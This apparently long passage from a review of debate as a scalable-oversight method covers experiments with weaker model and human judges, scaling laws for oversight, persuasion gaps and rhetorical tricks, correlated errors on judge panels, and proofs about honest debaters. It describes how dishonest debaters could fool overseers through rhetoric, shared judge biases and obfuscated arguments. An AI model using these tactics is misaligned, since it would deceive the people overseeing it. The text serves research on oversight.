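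One possible reason is that developers train models to answer questions rather than assess arguments. Telling the judges to reason step by step before the verdict either made no difference or made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a weak judge's own reasoning displaced the better reasoning in the debate. All four judges are now far behind current models, so the lasting result is that a judge could be too weak or too strong to benefit from debate.

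### Where a critic improved the verdict

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a weaker judge that can see everything. They used 976 competition programming problems and 120 ARC logic puzzles, with five pairings of a stronger debater and a weaker judge. They compared open consultancy with an exchange that added a critic that was free to agree.

They scored the judges by macro-F1. The F1 score for correct answers is

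2 × (correct answers accepted) / (correct answers + accepted answers)

The score for wrong answers is calculated the same way, using rejections instead of acceptances. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If a proposer is right 60.8% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer has an accuracy of 60.8%. But it scores 0.76 on correct answers and 0 on wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.38.

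| Task | Debater / judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

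The gain in the first row shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt, because consultancy then worked better. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the more reliable figure. Adding a second independent consultant to match the critic's compute did not close the gap on programming.

Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers. In the three pairings where debate helped, the F1 score for wrong answers rose by 21 to 25 points, while the score for correct answers rose by 4 to 7. On the logic puzzles, for example, a critic could point to a grid that contradicted the proposed rule.

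The solving gap does not explain which pairings gained. On programming, the pairing with an 8.5-point gap gained 14 points, while one with a 13.2-point gap gained nothing. Knowing that a model is better at checking answers than at producing them doesn't help either. This was true in all five pairings, but the judge may also be better at checking than at solving, in which case it doesn't need the critic.

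The checking gap does fit the results. Elasky and colleagues scored how well the critic's decision to agree or disagree matched the truth, and compared that with the judge's score when it saw only the answer. The gap was slightly negative for the gpt-oss models and 0.7 points for the weaker Qwen pairing, so those critics had almost no advantage over their judges. In the other three pairings, hearing the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 by at least 15 points, to within 3 points of the critic's own. Those critics must therefore have scored at least 12 points higher than their judges did with the answer alone.

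### Does the judge have to check the critic?

Elasky and colleagues add a second condition, that the judge must check criticisms rather than take them on trust. They reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts and counted how often the judge had worked something out for itself. In the three successful pairings, judges did this in 78% to 100% of cases, with or without a critic. The rate for gpt-oss-20B was 67% to 82% without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one. For Qwen3-4B, it was 61% to 67% without a critic and 25% to 53% with one. Those two judges tended to summarise the disagreement and then pick a side. The percentages are rough, because the programming review covered only about 20 transcripts for each kind of verdict.

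The evidence for this condition is weaker than that for the checking gap. In all five pairings, either both conditions held or both failed, so the experiment can't show that each is necessary. A later analysis by Elasky and colleagues also complicates the account. Qwen3.5-35B, one of the judges that checked most often, classified 88% of cases correctly when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Part of this drop occurs because critics tend to err on harder questions, but Elasky and colleagues still conclude that judges were probably rubber-stamping a critic that was better at the task.

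Rubber-stamping works well with a sincere critic, since a judge who copies the critic gets the same score as the critic. It would fail with a critic trained to get answers rejected, because the judge would also accept the critic's false objections. A developer could test for this by giving the judge some deliberately wrong critiques and counting how many it accepts. Elasky and colleagues recommend auditing both conditions before relying on debate, but the audit needs questions with known answers, and a judge that passes it may still fail on harder questions.

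### Results on mathematics

In June 2026 Elasky and colleagues added three sets of difficult mathematics problems. The table shows by how many points debate changed the judge's scores.

| Debater / judge | Macro-F1, compared with consultancy | Macro-F1, compared with the answer alone | Accuracy, compared with consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | +15.5 | +4.9 | +2.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | +6.4 | −0.4 | +5.0 |
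| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | +3.4 | −5.0 | +1.5 (not significant) |

With mathematics included, debate beat consultancy in five of eight combinations of task and models. But consultancy is a poor baseline here, because the proposer's extra speeches had made the judges worse. For the gpt-oss judge, debate avoided that harm but gave no further benefit. A developer scoring mathematics would get equally good results with less compute by showing this judge only the answer.

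A reader objected that macro-F1 favours judges who accept and reject in balanced proportions. Because consultancy makes judges accept more answers, debate could look better even if the judges were guessing in both protocols. Elasky and colleagues replied with a calculation for the stronger Qwen pairing on programming, whose judge accepted 79.0% of answers in debate and 86.4% in consultancy. Random acceptance at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about one point, while the actual difference was 14 points.

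They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. A judge that guesses gets a J of zero, however often it accepts answers. J measures how much a proposer gains in training by being right rather than wrong, so it is arguably the better measure for a developer. Compared with consultancy, debate raised J by 26 to 29 points in the three pairings that had gained on programming and logic, and by about 12 points in the two that gained on mathematics.

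### Is there a floor for the judge?

Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate helps only judges above a minimum level of capability, which varies with the subject. Below it, judges summarise arguments instead of checking them, and make elementary arithmetic mistakes when they do check. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) traces this idea to Irving and Askell, who proposed in 2019 that debate amplifies a judge's abilities only above some minimum. Gemma 7B's failure to benefit from debate in 2024 fits the same idea.

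Another explanation for the programming results is that the two judges that gained nothing from debate had critics no better than themselves. Those judges don't look like the worst checkers. With the answer alone, gpt-oss-20B scored 0.789 and Qwen3-4B scored 0.729, while Qwen3.5-35B, the only judge that gained from debate, scored 0.661. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the judges assessed answers from different proposers. Pairing Qwen3-4B with a much stronger critic would help settle the question, since the judge would be the obstacle if it still gained nothing.

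Elasky and colleagues stress that five pairings can support a hypothesis but not establish a law. The logic puzzles were also much harder than the programming problems, so it is hard to separate the checking gap from other differences in ability. Every judge came from the same developer as its critic, and usually from the same model family. Related models may be better than unrelated ones at interpreting each other's arguments, but they may also miss the same errors.

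A floor measured on small models may not apply to people either. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 study, human judges corrected their mistakes by reading debates, but weaker AI judges did not. The floor may also depend on the rules, since in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training runs a rebuttal helped a deliberately weakened judge but not the standard one.

### How success falls as the gap grows

If judges improve more slowly than debaters, a protocol that works today may stop working. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this with Elo ratings. They took each model's general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They also gave each model separate ratings for its skill as an overseer and as an adversary in four games. In the debate game, the judge is the overseer and wins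 by choosing the true answer. The usual Elo formula turns the gap between the judge's and debaters' ratings into the judge's chance of winning.

Suppose, as an example of such a curve, that overseers and adversaries of equal general ability are evenly matched, and that each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. The overseer's chance of success is then 50% with no gap, 36% when the adversary is 100 points ahead, 24% at 200 points and 9% at 400. In a debate over two answers, a success rate below 50% would mean that the judge does worse than a coin toss.

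The debates did not follow this curve. A judge's skill rose with its general ability, but the debaters' skill stayed flat on three of the four sets of questions. On the other set, both were mostly flat. Engels and colleagues expected this because debate is adversarial, so a more capable model can argue better for both the false answer and the true one. If the debaters' skill really does stay flat, a judge loses nothing when its debaters become more capable. But in a game where one model hid faults in programs and another looked for them, the model hiding the faults gained more from general ability than the one looking for them.

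The judge's rising line should be read with some caution, because one of the question sets was TruthfulQA, and a better model may know more of those answers without any debate. Each set also had only 20 questions, and the models were prompted rather than trained to win.

Engels and colleagues also asked whether a large gap could be crossed in steps. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. On the curve above, two steps of 200 points succeed 6% of the time (24% × 24%), which is worse than the 9% for a single step of 400. Steps help when overseeing is the easier role. If overseers had a 400-point advantage over adversaries of equal general ability, a single step of 400 would succeed 50% of the time. Two steps of 200 would each succeed 76% of the time,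 so both would succeed 58% of the time.

With the fitted ratings and the best number of steps, the estimated chance of success across a 400-point gap was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games. Debate's figure is barely above chance, since a judge that picks a debater at random is right half the time. Random play almost never wins the other games. If 51.7% is treated as the accuracy of a single verdict, the payoff to honesty is about 0.03.

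### When one debater is stronger

So far the two debaters have been about equally skilled. Making both stronger seems at worst harmless. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues rated five debaters, ranging from Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro using the best of four drafts. All five did better when defending the true answer. Judges were somewhat more accurate with stronger debaters when a text was hidden from the judge, and about equally accurate otherwise. These results don't show what happens when only one debater gets stronger.

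The best evidence on how far debaters outmatch the judge comes from law. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the human judges had disagreed. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) wrote arguments for both parties. Twenty model judges, counting different reasoning settings of a model separately, then read the facts and one argument for each party. The two arguments always came from different models, and neither model replied to the other.

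Advocates were assigned sides at random, so each would win about half its cases if the judge ignored the arguments. On average, the stronger advocate in a pair won 58% to 71% of cases, depending on the judge. GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o was usually the most uneven match, and GPT-5.1 won between 63% and just over 90% of those cases.

Some of that advantage may be legitimate, since a stronger advocate may win partly by finding better legal points. In a follow-up test, a model that had read a summary of the real lawyers' arguments faced the same model without the summary. The informed version won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. The cases have no agreed answers, so the study can't show how often skill led a judge to the wrong result.

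A judge may give the stronger advocate little advantage because it decides the case for itself or because it can't tell the arguments apart, so a small advantage doesn't necessarily mean the judge is good. Suttle and Lillis ran two more tests to distinguish these explanations. In one, they reversed the order of the parties. In the other, they asked the judge to decide without hearing any arguments, then showed it GPT-5.1's argument for the opposite result.

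| Judge | Stronger advocate's average win rate | Verdicts that changed when the order was reversed | Verdicts that changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning | 61% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 58% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with reasoning | 70% | 27% | 82% |

(Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro in the last two columns.) The second and third measures show that GPT-5-nano was close to guessing when it heard both sides and was easily persuaded when it heard only one, although the first measure makes it look as independent as Gemini 3 Pro.

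A rough calculation shows how much a persuasion gap of this size could hurt an honest debater. Suppose the true side wins 70% of debates between equal debaters, which is odds of 7 to 3. Suppose also that truth and skill each multiply a debater's odds of winning, as advantages do in the Elo system. A liar skilled enough to win 71% of evenly balanced cases would cut the honest side's chance of winning to 49%. One who could win 90% would cut it to 21%, so the judge would believe the lie about four times in five. Telling the truth would still be the better strategy for both debaters, because it improves the odds of whoever does it.

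Using two copies of one model is the simplest protection against a mismatch between debaters, which is one reason self-play suits debate. But one copy can still gain an advantage from its role. In the 2026 training runs, the critic learned to win almost every debate against a proposer that shared its weights. The rules and the training created this gap, so a designer has to keep measuring it during training.

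When the debaters have to be different models, the designer can run each debate twice, with the debaters swapping sides the second time. This stops skill from favouring either answer. With the 90% advocate in the example, the honest side would win 21% of the time with the weaker debater and 95% with the stronger one, an average of 58%. But the payoff to honesty is still only 0.16, compared with 0.40 for equal debaters.

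## Judges' prior beliefs, rhetoric and panels of judges

The verdict also depends on who judges. A designer can choose judges with particular knowledge or beliefs, decide how much to tell them about the debaters, and use one judge or several. Using several judges helps correct for an unreliable one only if they make different mistakes.

### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose three judges are each right 60% of the time and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, all three are right 21.6% of the time (0.6³) and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6² × 0.4), so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. Five such judges would reach 68.3%. If the three always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time, no more often than a single judge.

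A panel can be less accurate than a single judge when some questions mislead most judges. Suppose each judge is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, where the false answer sounds better. The average is again 60%. A majority of three is right 97.2% of the time on the easy half and 21.6% on the misleading half, which averages 59.4%. On the misleading half, the payoff to honesty falls from −0.4 to about −0.57, so the panel strengthens the incentive to lie that already existed with a single judge.

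Human judges seem to make some errors that a second judge could catch and others that a second judge might repeat. Khan and colleagues traced 25 mistaken debate verdicts partly to judges who misread the debate or missed key evidence, which a second reader might well have caught. In 14 mistaken consultancy verdicts, judges went along with a wrong consultant despite having no plausible evidence, and a second judge may be just as trusting.

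Model judges share many of their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of two judges on a panel of nine models. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

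Repeated votes from one model add even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the small model Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Combining good models doesn't reliably help either. The best of ten three-model juries in *SLMJury* (2026) was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best single judge.

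A developer needs questions with known answers to detect the problem, because the judges' rate of agreement doesn't reveal it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that model judges share training data, model families and later training, so their agreement may reflect a common flaw. According to *Decision System Engineering* (2026), averaging the judges' scores preserves such an error, and the scores alone don't show it.

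*RoPoLL* shows that one corrupted judge can shift the plain average of a panel's scores by any amount, and proposes another way of combining scores that tolerates corruption in up to half the panel. This would help if a debater has learned to fool one judge, but not if it has found a weakness that most of the judges share.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Prior beliefs are one likely source of shared error. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o argued both sides in debates and one assigned side in consultancies. It cited sources, and the judges could ask questions. The judges answered before and after each of 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

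Judge accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancies. Mainstream judges' accuracy rose 7 points in debates and fell more than 7 in consultancies. Sceptics' accuracy rose 7 points in debates and 5 in consultancies, and their final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two protocols.

However, the two groups started out about equally accurate, at 64% and 62% in the debates, so the sceptics' general views had not made them much worse at judging these claims. The study shows that debate can help people with opinions, but it is a weaker test of whether debate helps people whose opinions cause them to misjudge the claims.

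Carro and colleagues (2026) built that test into their questions. They chose ten little-known scientific and technological developments and paired each specific question with a broader belief. For instance, someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft is more likely to believe that the United States only funded research into supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, when in fact it banned such flights. About half the participants in each experiment held the false broader belief. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and the five experiments produced 507 human judgments.

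Among 92 people who read a debate and then answered the question it had covered, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among 80 people who questioned a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate most helped people with the false broader belief, whose accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, though most of them still ended up wrong. Another 89 people answered a related question that the debate had not covered, and 58.4% were right, which is too close to chance to show that the correction carried over to related questions.

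The final scores alone don't show that debate beat consultancy here, because the 9-point difference is little more than one standard error and the two groups started 10 points apart. Judges' changes of mind are more informative. The next table, calculated from the figures in both studies, shows these changes separately for judges who started out wrong and those who started out right.

| Judges | Protocol | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
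|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges, COVID-19 claims | Debate | 43% | 13% |
| Mainstream judges, COVID-19 claims | Consultancy | 42% | 36% |
| All judges, scientific developments | Debate | 35% | 11% |
| All judges, scientific developments | Consultancy | 41% | 44% |

Debates and consultancies corrected mistakes about equally often, but consultants talked many more people out of the right answer. This is partly because half the consultants were assigned to argue for something false. Sceptics in the COVID-19 study also showed no significant difference between the protocols in how they changed their minds.

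Consultancy also left people with unjustified confidence. In the study by Carro and colleagues, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 in consultancies, although accuracy did not improve, and from 58 to 68 in debates. Rahman and colleagues measured the squared error of judges' confidence, where lower is better and always answering "50%" scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.335 after consultancies and 0.231 after debates, so even after debates they did only slightly better than if they had always answered "50%".

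Judges' confidence was still somewhat related to their accuracy. When Carro and colleagues kept only the debate verdicts with a confidence of at least 85, accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, but this removed nearly three quarters of the verdicts. A developer could use the same filter, though a trained debater might then learn to make judges feel sure.

### Judges who know what the model thinks

Knowing the stronger model's answer can also bias a judge. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who knew that a model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, here that the model is probably right.

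In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, with help from a chatbot whose answers were right 75% of the time. Half the participants first read model-written arguments for both answers. This group's final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned tests found no significant benefit. Participants would have scored 75% by always accepting the chatbot's answer.

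The opposing arguments did help when the chatbot was wrong. People who had read them moved less towards its answer and were more accurate on those questions. Kenton and colleagues had found a similar pattern with model judges in 2024. Open debate caught more of the model's mistakes than open consultancy did, but it did not raise overall accuracy.

The second study gave people much more time. In it, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half also received the model's suggestions about what to check. Those with suggestions were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without. Ten people who did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers also scored 73%.

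Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in a second wave, where each correct answer could earn a $15 bonus. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims behind it. Model judges that could make a few factual queries had made the same mistake when they confirmed a debater's true but irrelevant statement.

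Recchia and colleagues also warn of "implicit consultancy", in which a judge who can guess what a trusted model would say has in effect heard from a consultant before the debate begins. Designers therefore have a reason to hide which answer the model prefers. A debate with assigned sides can hide this preference, but a proposer-critic protocol can't, because the judge has to see the proposal. The two studies did not test whether hiding the preference would help.

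### Debate and the beliefs of model judges

Carro and colleagues also showed their debates to model judges, with mixed results. These judges had no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
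| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, were statistically significant. Unlike the human judges, most of the models could answer most of the questions correctly without a debate, so a debate could raise their accuracy only a little but could lower it a lot. The results therefore don't show that people are better than models at assessing arguments.

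The researchers told some model judges to hold the false broader belief and others to hold the true one. After Claude Sonnet 4 judges read a debate, accuracy fell from 13% to 8% among those told to hold the false belief and rose from 91% to 93% among those told to hold the true one. The same arguments moved each group further towards its assigned belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges told to hold the false belief instead improved from 4% to 20%.

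The prompt asked the judges to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the arguments were strong enough. A model that kept giving the wrong answer may therefore have been playing its assigned role. Assigned beliefs had a more encouraging effect in the COVID-19 study, where Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 views of their human participants. It was right 77.3% of the time after debates, compared with 69.8% without a persona. Telling the debaters about the judge's persona did not make the judge easier to fool (accuracy was 78.5%), but the debaters had not been trained to exploit this information.

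### Rhetoric that works for either side

Judges who have no opinion on the question may still share a weakness for certain styles of argument. Liu and colleagues tested four in their debates about detective stories:

- **Anchoring**, which presents a favourable framing early so that it colours what follows.
- **Fallacies**, such as a false choice between two options or a hasty generalisation.
- **Jargon**, which makes an argument sound expert without adding substance.
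- **Verbosity**, which makes it longer.

For each of the four stories, they generated one ordinary debate and 16 altered ones, applying each style twice to each side. They rewrote the altered side's accusation and rebuttal and kept its opponent's speeches the same. This made 68 debates for the 369 participants.

The styles shifted verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None of these individual effects was statistically significant, and the study found no evidence that any style worked better than the others.

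The researchers had also selected the debates for their effect on models, keeping an altered debate only if at least one of six model judges switched towards the manipulated side and none switched away. They regenerated the rest. The 8.6 points therefore don't measure how well these styles work in general. They are more relevant to training, which would also keep whatever moved a model judge. They suggest that some of those tricks would work on people too.

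In the unaltered debates, having the true answer raised a debater's chance of winning by about 7 points, though this estimate is rough and affected by speaking order. If a style adds 8.6 points, training would reward rhetoric at least as strongly as honesty. Honest debaters can use the style too, and if both sides use it equally well, its effects may cancel out. But if only the liar uses it, 8.6 points would be enough to turn a narrow advantage for the truth into a disadvantage.

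Only 30% of the people who read an altered debate could identify the manipulated side. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Noticing the style may have helped them discount it, or they may have been more careful readers. Among the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, checklists that direct judges to the evidence and the logic, as researchers have proposed for courts.

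### Votes, deliberation and the case for juries

*Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) is mainly about systematic errors like these. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, Voudouris and colleagues argue that such errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that juries with diverse members might reduce the risk. Even a large jury would preserve the error if its members shared the same bias. Voudouris and colleagues leave open how juries should use confidence, how diverse they need to be, whether members should deliberate, and whether juries should include both people and models.

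Carro and colleagues provide some early evidence on panels of judges. After their experiments, they put human judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and combined their separate verdicts. The members never met, so these were not real juries. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When each vote was weighted in proportion to the judge's confidence, accuracy was 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% afterwards, the best result for any human protocol in the study.

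Both figures are for groups, so most of that improvement came from the debate. Individual judges in the experiments that supplied the verdicts were right about 59% of the time after reading a debate. If their errors were independent, a majority of three would be right about 63% of the time, close to the observed 62.5%. The comparison is rough because the groups did not include every judge. Weighting by confidence changed the result in a net two groups out of 72, which is weak evidence for that rule.

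The groups also show the limits of voting. After the debate, weighted voting was right in 86% of groups where most members had started with the true broader belief, but in only 44% of groups where most had started with the false one. If a designer recruited every judge from a population with the same misconception, most groups would start with a majority who held the false belief.

Discussion did not significantly improve people's accuracy in two experiments. In one, small groups discussed the debate in a chat room for 3 to 10 minutes, and their accuracy was 63.0% before and 62.2% after. In the other, each person exchanged views with two models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the change was not significant.

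Deliberation among model judges can go wrong. The researchers gave each judge on a panel a true or false broader belief and had the panel discuss the debate over three rounds. In panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges, those in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, 54% of minority judges gave in. Requiring consensus also lowered the panels' accuracy from 49% to 44%.

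Without a consensus requirement, minority judges who were right gave in more often than those who were wrong, at least when every judge was the same model:

| Panel | Minority judges who gave up the right answer | Minority judges who gave up the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three judges, same model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven judges, same model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, different models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
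| Seven judges, different models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In three-judge panels where every judge was the same model, minority judges who were right gave in more often than those who were wrong, even though they had been more confident. This is a worrying sign for the premise that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, but the difference was not significant once the researchers controlled for confidence. The wrong judges may also have held more stubbornly to the beliefs they were instructed to hold. The clearest finding is the reversal in seven-judge panels of different models, where deliberation raised accuracy from 58% to 64%.

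These results support the warning about shared bias, since enlarging panels from three judges to seven did not significantly improve final accuracy under any rule tested. They also give some support to diversity, but the diverse panels differed in both their models and their assigned personas, so either could explain the benefit. Carro and colleagues did not test whether diverse panels help when judges vote without deliberating.

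The argument for diverse juries concerns a harder case than any of these experiments tested. Carro and colleagues assigned their debaters fixed statements, so the results measure how panels perform on average. Voudouris and colleagues consider the worst claim that a dishonest debater could find. Diversity might protect against such a debater because it would have to find a claim that fools several different judges at once. Testing this would require training debaters against a panel, then checking whether they find fewer winning falsehoods than debaters trained against a single judge.

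## Protocols with proofs that honesty wins

In the experiments so far, judges had to weigh whole arguments, and their biases affected the verdicts. Theorists have looked for rules that narrow a dispute to one small step. The judge then only has to be reliable about steps of that size, and theorists can prove that the honest side wins. Each proof assumes something about what the debaters can compute and what kind of argument they are having.

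### Narrowing a dispute by halves

Suppose Alice says there are seven prime numbers below 16. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), so Bob objects. The rules make Alice give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to seven. Bob picks the half he disputes, and Alice then splits that half in the same way.

| Range in dispute | True count | Alice's count | Alice's split | Bob disputes |
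|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 6 | 7 | 4 in 0 to 7, 3 in 8 to 15 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 2 | 3 | 1 in 8 to 11, 2 in 12 to 15 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 12 to 13, 1 in 14 to 15 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 0 | 1 | 14 is not prime, 15 is prime | 15 |

The judge only has to check a few additions and see that 15 is 3 times 5. If Alice's total is false, at least one of her halves is false too, so Bob always has something to dispute. If she had given the true total, she could have split it truthfully every time and Bob could not have won. Doubling the range adds only one split, so a dispute about the primes below 2¹⁰⁰, a 31-digit number, takes 100 splits.

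Irving and colleagues used this game in 2018 to illustrate a theorem about what debate can decide. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Without debaters, this judge can answer only questions it can work out quickly. With one debater, it can also answer questions whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. Each further turn lets it answer harder questions. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, a debate with perfect play decides every problem in **PSPACE**, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These include counting the primes in a huge range and working out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of moves.

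The proof is short because computer scientists already knew how to restate every PSPACE question in the form "Does Alice have a first move such that, for every reply by Bob, she has a second move such that ... a quick check at the end favours her?" This is the same as asking whether Alice can win a debate in which the judge carries out that check, so with perfect play she wins exactly when the answer is yes.

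However, perfect play can require unlimited computing power. Bob has to know the true count in each half to pick the false half, which is easy below 16 but infeasible below 2¹⁰⁰. Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy and do not expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### Obfuscated arguments

The halving game fails if Bob knows that a claim is false but can't tell which part is false. In the dispute over 391, Bob could find the factors. Suppose instead that the number is a 600-digit product of two 300-digit primes. A fast test shows that it is not prime without revealing its factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to factor a number that large.

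Alice can still argue that the number is prime. She divides all the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but neither Alice nor Bob knows which one. If Bob picks a range, she divides it again. A physicist shown an elaborate design for a perpetual-motion machine has the same problem, because she knows from the laws of physics that the machine can't work but doesn't know which part of the design is wrong.

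Barnes and Christiano described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020), after it arose in their experiments with debate. In its simplest form, an argument has N steps, exactly one of them is false, and neither debater can tell which. The honest debater can do no better than pick a step at random, which exposes the flaw with probability 1/N. A liar with a 1,000-step argument therefore wins 99.9% of the time. If Alice would always win by being honest, her payoff to honesty is only 0.001.

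The judge can't solve this by believing Bob whenever he says there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about any long, correct argument.

### Cross-examination

Barnes and colleagues had already proposed cross-examination to counter a different trick, in which a debater uses an ambiguous term and settles its meaning later. Suppose Alice argues that a company is profitable, and her argument works only if "income" includes a loan in one step and excludes it in another. She can defend whichever step Bob challenges by choosing the meaning that makes that step true.

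Under cross-examination, Bob can put the question to a copy of Alice that has not seen the later part of the debate. The copy has to commit to one meaning without knowing which one Alice will need. If its answer contradicts hers, the judge sees the contradiction. This is easy to arrange with a language model, because the designer can rerun the same model without the later messages.

Cross-examination also extends the 2018 theorem from PSPACE to NEXP, a class of problems whose solutions may have exponentially long proofs. No debater could write out such a proof, but Bob can ask separate copies of Alice about different parts of it. Since the copies can't coordinate, their answers are consistent only if they all describe the same proof.

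This doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. Every copy of Alice will say that a given range of numbers contains no factors, so there is no contradiction to expose. The extended theorem also still assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

### Doubly-efficient debate

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) designed protocols in which an honest debater can beat a liar with unlimited computing power. The honest debater needs only a little more computing power than it takes to solve the problem, and the number of human judgments stays the same however long the solution is.

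In the simplest version, both debaters start with a procedure that would give the right answer if someone followed it correctly. Some of its steps may call for human judgment.

1. Alice follows the procedure and writes down the result of every step.
2. Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong, and the earlier results that it used.
3. The judge looks only at that step and those results, consults a person if the step needs human judgment, and decides who is right.

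An honest Bob can't get lost in Alice's argument, because he can follow the same procedure and compare his record with hers. The first entry that differs is her mistake. In the dispute over the 600-digit number, the agreed procedure could be the fast primality test, and Alice would not be allowed to offer a list of ranges instead. For a long legal contract, a person might have to assess only a few sentences.

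People often disagree, so a second version allows human judgments to vary. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn, in which Alice must exclude studies with clear flaws.

1. At each step, Alice states the probability of a given result. She might say that a person would find a clear flaw in a particular study with probability 3/4.
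2. The debaters draw a result at random with that probability. Both contribute to the random number, so neither can control it.
3. Bob either lets the debate continue or stops it to dispute Alice's probability.
4. If Bob stops the debate, the judge puts that one question to a sample of people. Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 3/4, and Bob wins if it isn't.
5. If Bob never stops the debate, the result of the last step decides it.

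The honest side wins at least 60% of the time whatever the liar does, so its expected payoff is at least 0.2. If the debaters repeat the debate 101 times and the majority result decides the winner, the honest side wins about 98% of the time.

The second version also requires that small errors do not build up. If every probability in the procedure is off by at most ε, the probability of the final answer must be off by at most Kε, for some modest number K. Averaging many people's answers meets this condition, but checking whether an odd number of them said yes does not, because one changed answer reverses the result.

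The number of human judgments depends on K, not on the length of the procedure. With the published protocol's constants and K = 1, the judge needs 192 × 150² × ln 100 answers to the disputed question, or about 20 million. The theorem therefore shows how the number of judgments grows, but not that the protocol is practical. A practical version would have to use far fewer answers and accept a weaker guarantee.

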